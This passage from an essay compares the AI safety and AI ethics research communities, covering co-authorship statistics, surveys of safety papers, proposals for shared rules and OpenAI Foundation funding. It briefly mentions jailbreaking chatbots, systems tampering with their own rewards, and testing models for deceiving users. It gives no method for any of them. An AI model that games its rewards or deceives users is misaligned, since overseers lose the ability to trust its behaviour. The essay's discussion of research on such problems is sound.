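Levine's account also leaves out some catastrophic risks, such as a model following an attacker's request for help shutting down a power grid. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the OpenAI Foundation, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's early team thought that whether AI benefited society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considers alignment critical but thinks it is only part of what society needs.

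Both fields therefore deal with accidents and with deliberate harm. They can share technical research on accidents, but for deliberate harm they mostly need rules about who may use AI and for what.

### How separate are the researchers?

To measure how often the two fields work together, Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search found 11,831 papers, and a language model discarded those that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 by 20,690 people. Judged by their keywords, 44.6 per cent of these were purely about safety, 45.9 per cent purely about ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed.

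They next built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. They also report 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These three figures are exactly consistent if the calculation ignores everyone who used both vocabularies, about half of the researchers in the network. In that case, out of every 100 remaining collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

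The divide is real, because about half of those researchers' collaborations would have crossed it if they had chosen partners at random. But the 83.1 per cent figure covers only people who never mix the two vocabularies, so we can infer little from it about the half who do.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appear on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would appear in any network with the same shape.

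The evidence on distance is similarly mixed. About 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. Yet only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers are that close. AI ethics seems to be a loosely connected field, which accounts for some of its distance from AI safety.

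The keywords describe a paper's subject and methods but don't show whether it is about the present or the future. Roytburg and Miller count "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) as a safety term, although people do it to today's chatbots. So many of the papers they class as pure safety may have nothing to do with extinction.

### What safety papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined that possibility in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". By 1 November 2023 they had found 2,666 papers, plus 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They read these to narrow them to 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

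The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, for example a system that misclassifies pictures because some of its training labels were wrong. The next largest was about poor monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect. Papers directly about existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, along with studies of systems that tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary engineering safety, and that treating it as mainly about extinction shuts out people who could contribute.

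The review's search was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering, because engineers use "robust" for any system that copes with bad data. It also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where people worried about existential risk publish much of their work, a limitation it acknowledges. Papers on AI whose goals differ from people's preferences, which bear on loss of control, were in a separate, larger group. The review shows that many researchers mean something practical by "AI safety", but it can't show what Coefficient Giving's grants pay for.

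Not all practical safety work is useful to AI ethicists, either. For example, a camera system that recognises faces reliably in bad light is more robust, but it is also better at surveillance.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Academics were proposing ways to reconcile the two fields well before 2023. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the usual labels combine four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. Today's biased software, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. They thought researchers had neglected such cases because they didn't fit either label.

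They wanted researchers to state their assumptions and learn why others had different priorities. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, because few experts expected it soon. Critics replied that Nick Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Clearer language can prevent that sort of misunderstanding, but a donor who understands AI Now's priorities may still not fund them.

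In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the two sides cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people support the same rule for different reasons and leave the deeper argument for later. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the argument won't end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. For AI, they suggested cooperating on military uses, disinformation, surveillance and manipulation, and the publication of research that people could misuse. They also proposed joint research on whether companies fix a biased or unsafe product after someone publicly names it.

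Illinois, for example, has laws on both hiring discrimination and frontier models. An AI ethicist and someone worried about extinction could jointly oppose a federal law that would override both, without agreeing on which matters more.

Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can break when circumstances change, cut short a useful argument, or produce principles too vague to act on. They also accept that some projects will matter to only one group.

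The *International AI Safety Report* has had some of these problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the 2025 edition, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, which work on the risks of advanced models. Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, both critics of the extinction warnings, contributed to it. Roytburg and Miller say such reports largely neglect bias. That is too harsh on the 2025 edition but fair to the 2026 edition, which left bias out. Bengio and colleagues still list 2026 reviewers from both camps, including Roel Dobbe, who helped write an AI Now report in 2018, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

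### Objections from both sides

AI ethicists have reason to fear that cooperation will mean putting off fairness until someone has dealt with speculative future risks, a worry Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Some critics also question whether the safety community contributes anything distinctive. The 383 papers give this doubt some support, since engineers had long studied many of the same problems under other names.

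Some AI safety engineers find calls for justice or inclusivity too vague to build into a model. Others argue that halting work on the most powerful systems would also prevent many lesser harms, but that fixing a biased model does little to make a superhuman one safe and could take money and talent from research that would. Their point about fixing biased models is reasonable, but a halt would do nothing about the simpler software that courts and welfare offices already use.

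A well-known AI safety blogger has argued that concern about one danger from AI usually helps with the others. Explaining a new danger rarely makes people less afraid of the old ones, and most measures against one danger are harmless or useful against another. The exceptions, according to the blogger, are that a fixed budget forces a choice and that some quick fixes for today's models won't work on stronger ones. The blogger also thinks the political damage has been to safety work, because hostility to AI ethics has made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration.

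The exception for fixed budgets is large, because the hijacking charge is partly about budgets. At least one prominent critic has come to accept the argument as it applies to politics. Narayanan, who had made the distraction charge in 2023, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the two coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

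### One donor for both

The OpenAI Foundation funds both kinds of work through a single programme, AI resilience. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the programme would start with children and young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, had added cybersecurity by June. Neither said how much money each area would get.

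The model safety money will go to independent testing, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research. The foundation's work on young people will begin with independent research on how AI affects their relationships, learning and development. The two subjects overlap most in testing. An institute that checks whether a model deceives its users could also check how it answers a distressed teenager. A study that follows schoolchildren for several years has much less in common with alignment research.

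The foundation is also in an awkward position on this subject because it owns a large stake in the company that makes ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation's plans came as lawsuits accused chatbots of worsening mental health crises. According to the technology newsletter Sources, Zaremba had worked at that company for more than a decade. Researchers who use the foundation's money to study harm to teenagers will need guarantees that they can publish whatever they find.

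OpenAI made a smaller contribution of its own in November 2026, when it signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum and promised $2 million to an international research network, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. The money will help researchers develop shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children.

Putting both subjects in one programme could make them compete more directly. Money that Coefficient Giving spends on alignment research might otherwise have gone to preventing pandemics or improving the lives of farm animals. At the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, a larger grant for alignment could take money directly from the budget for research on teenagers.
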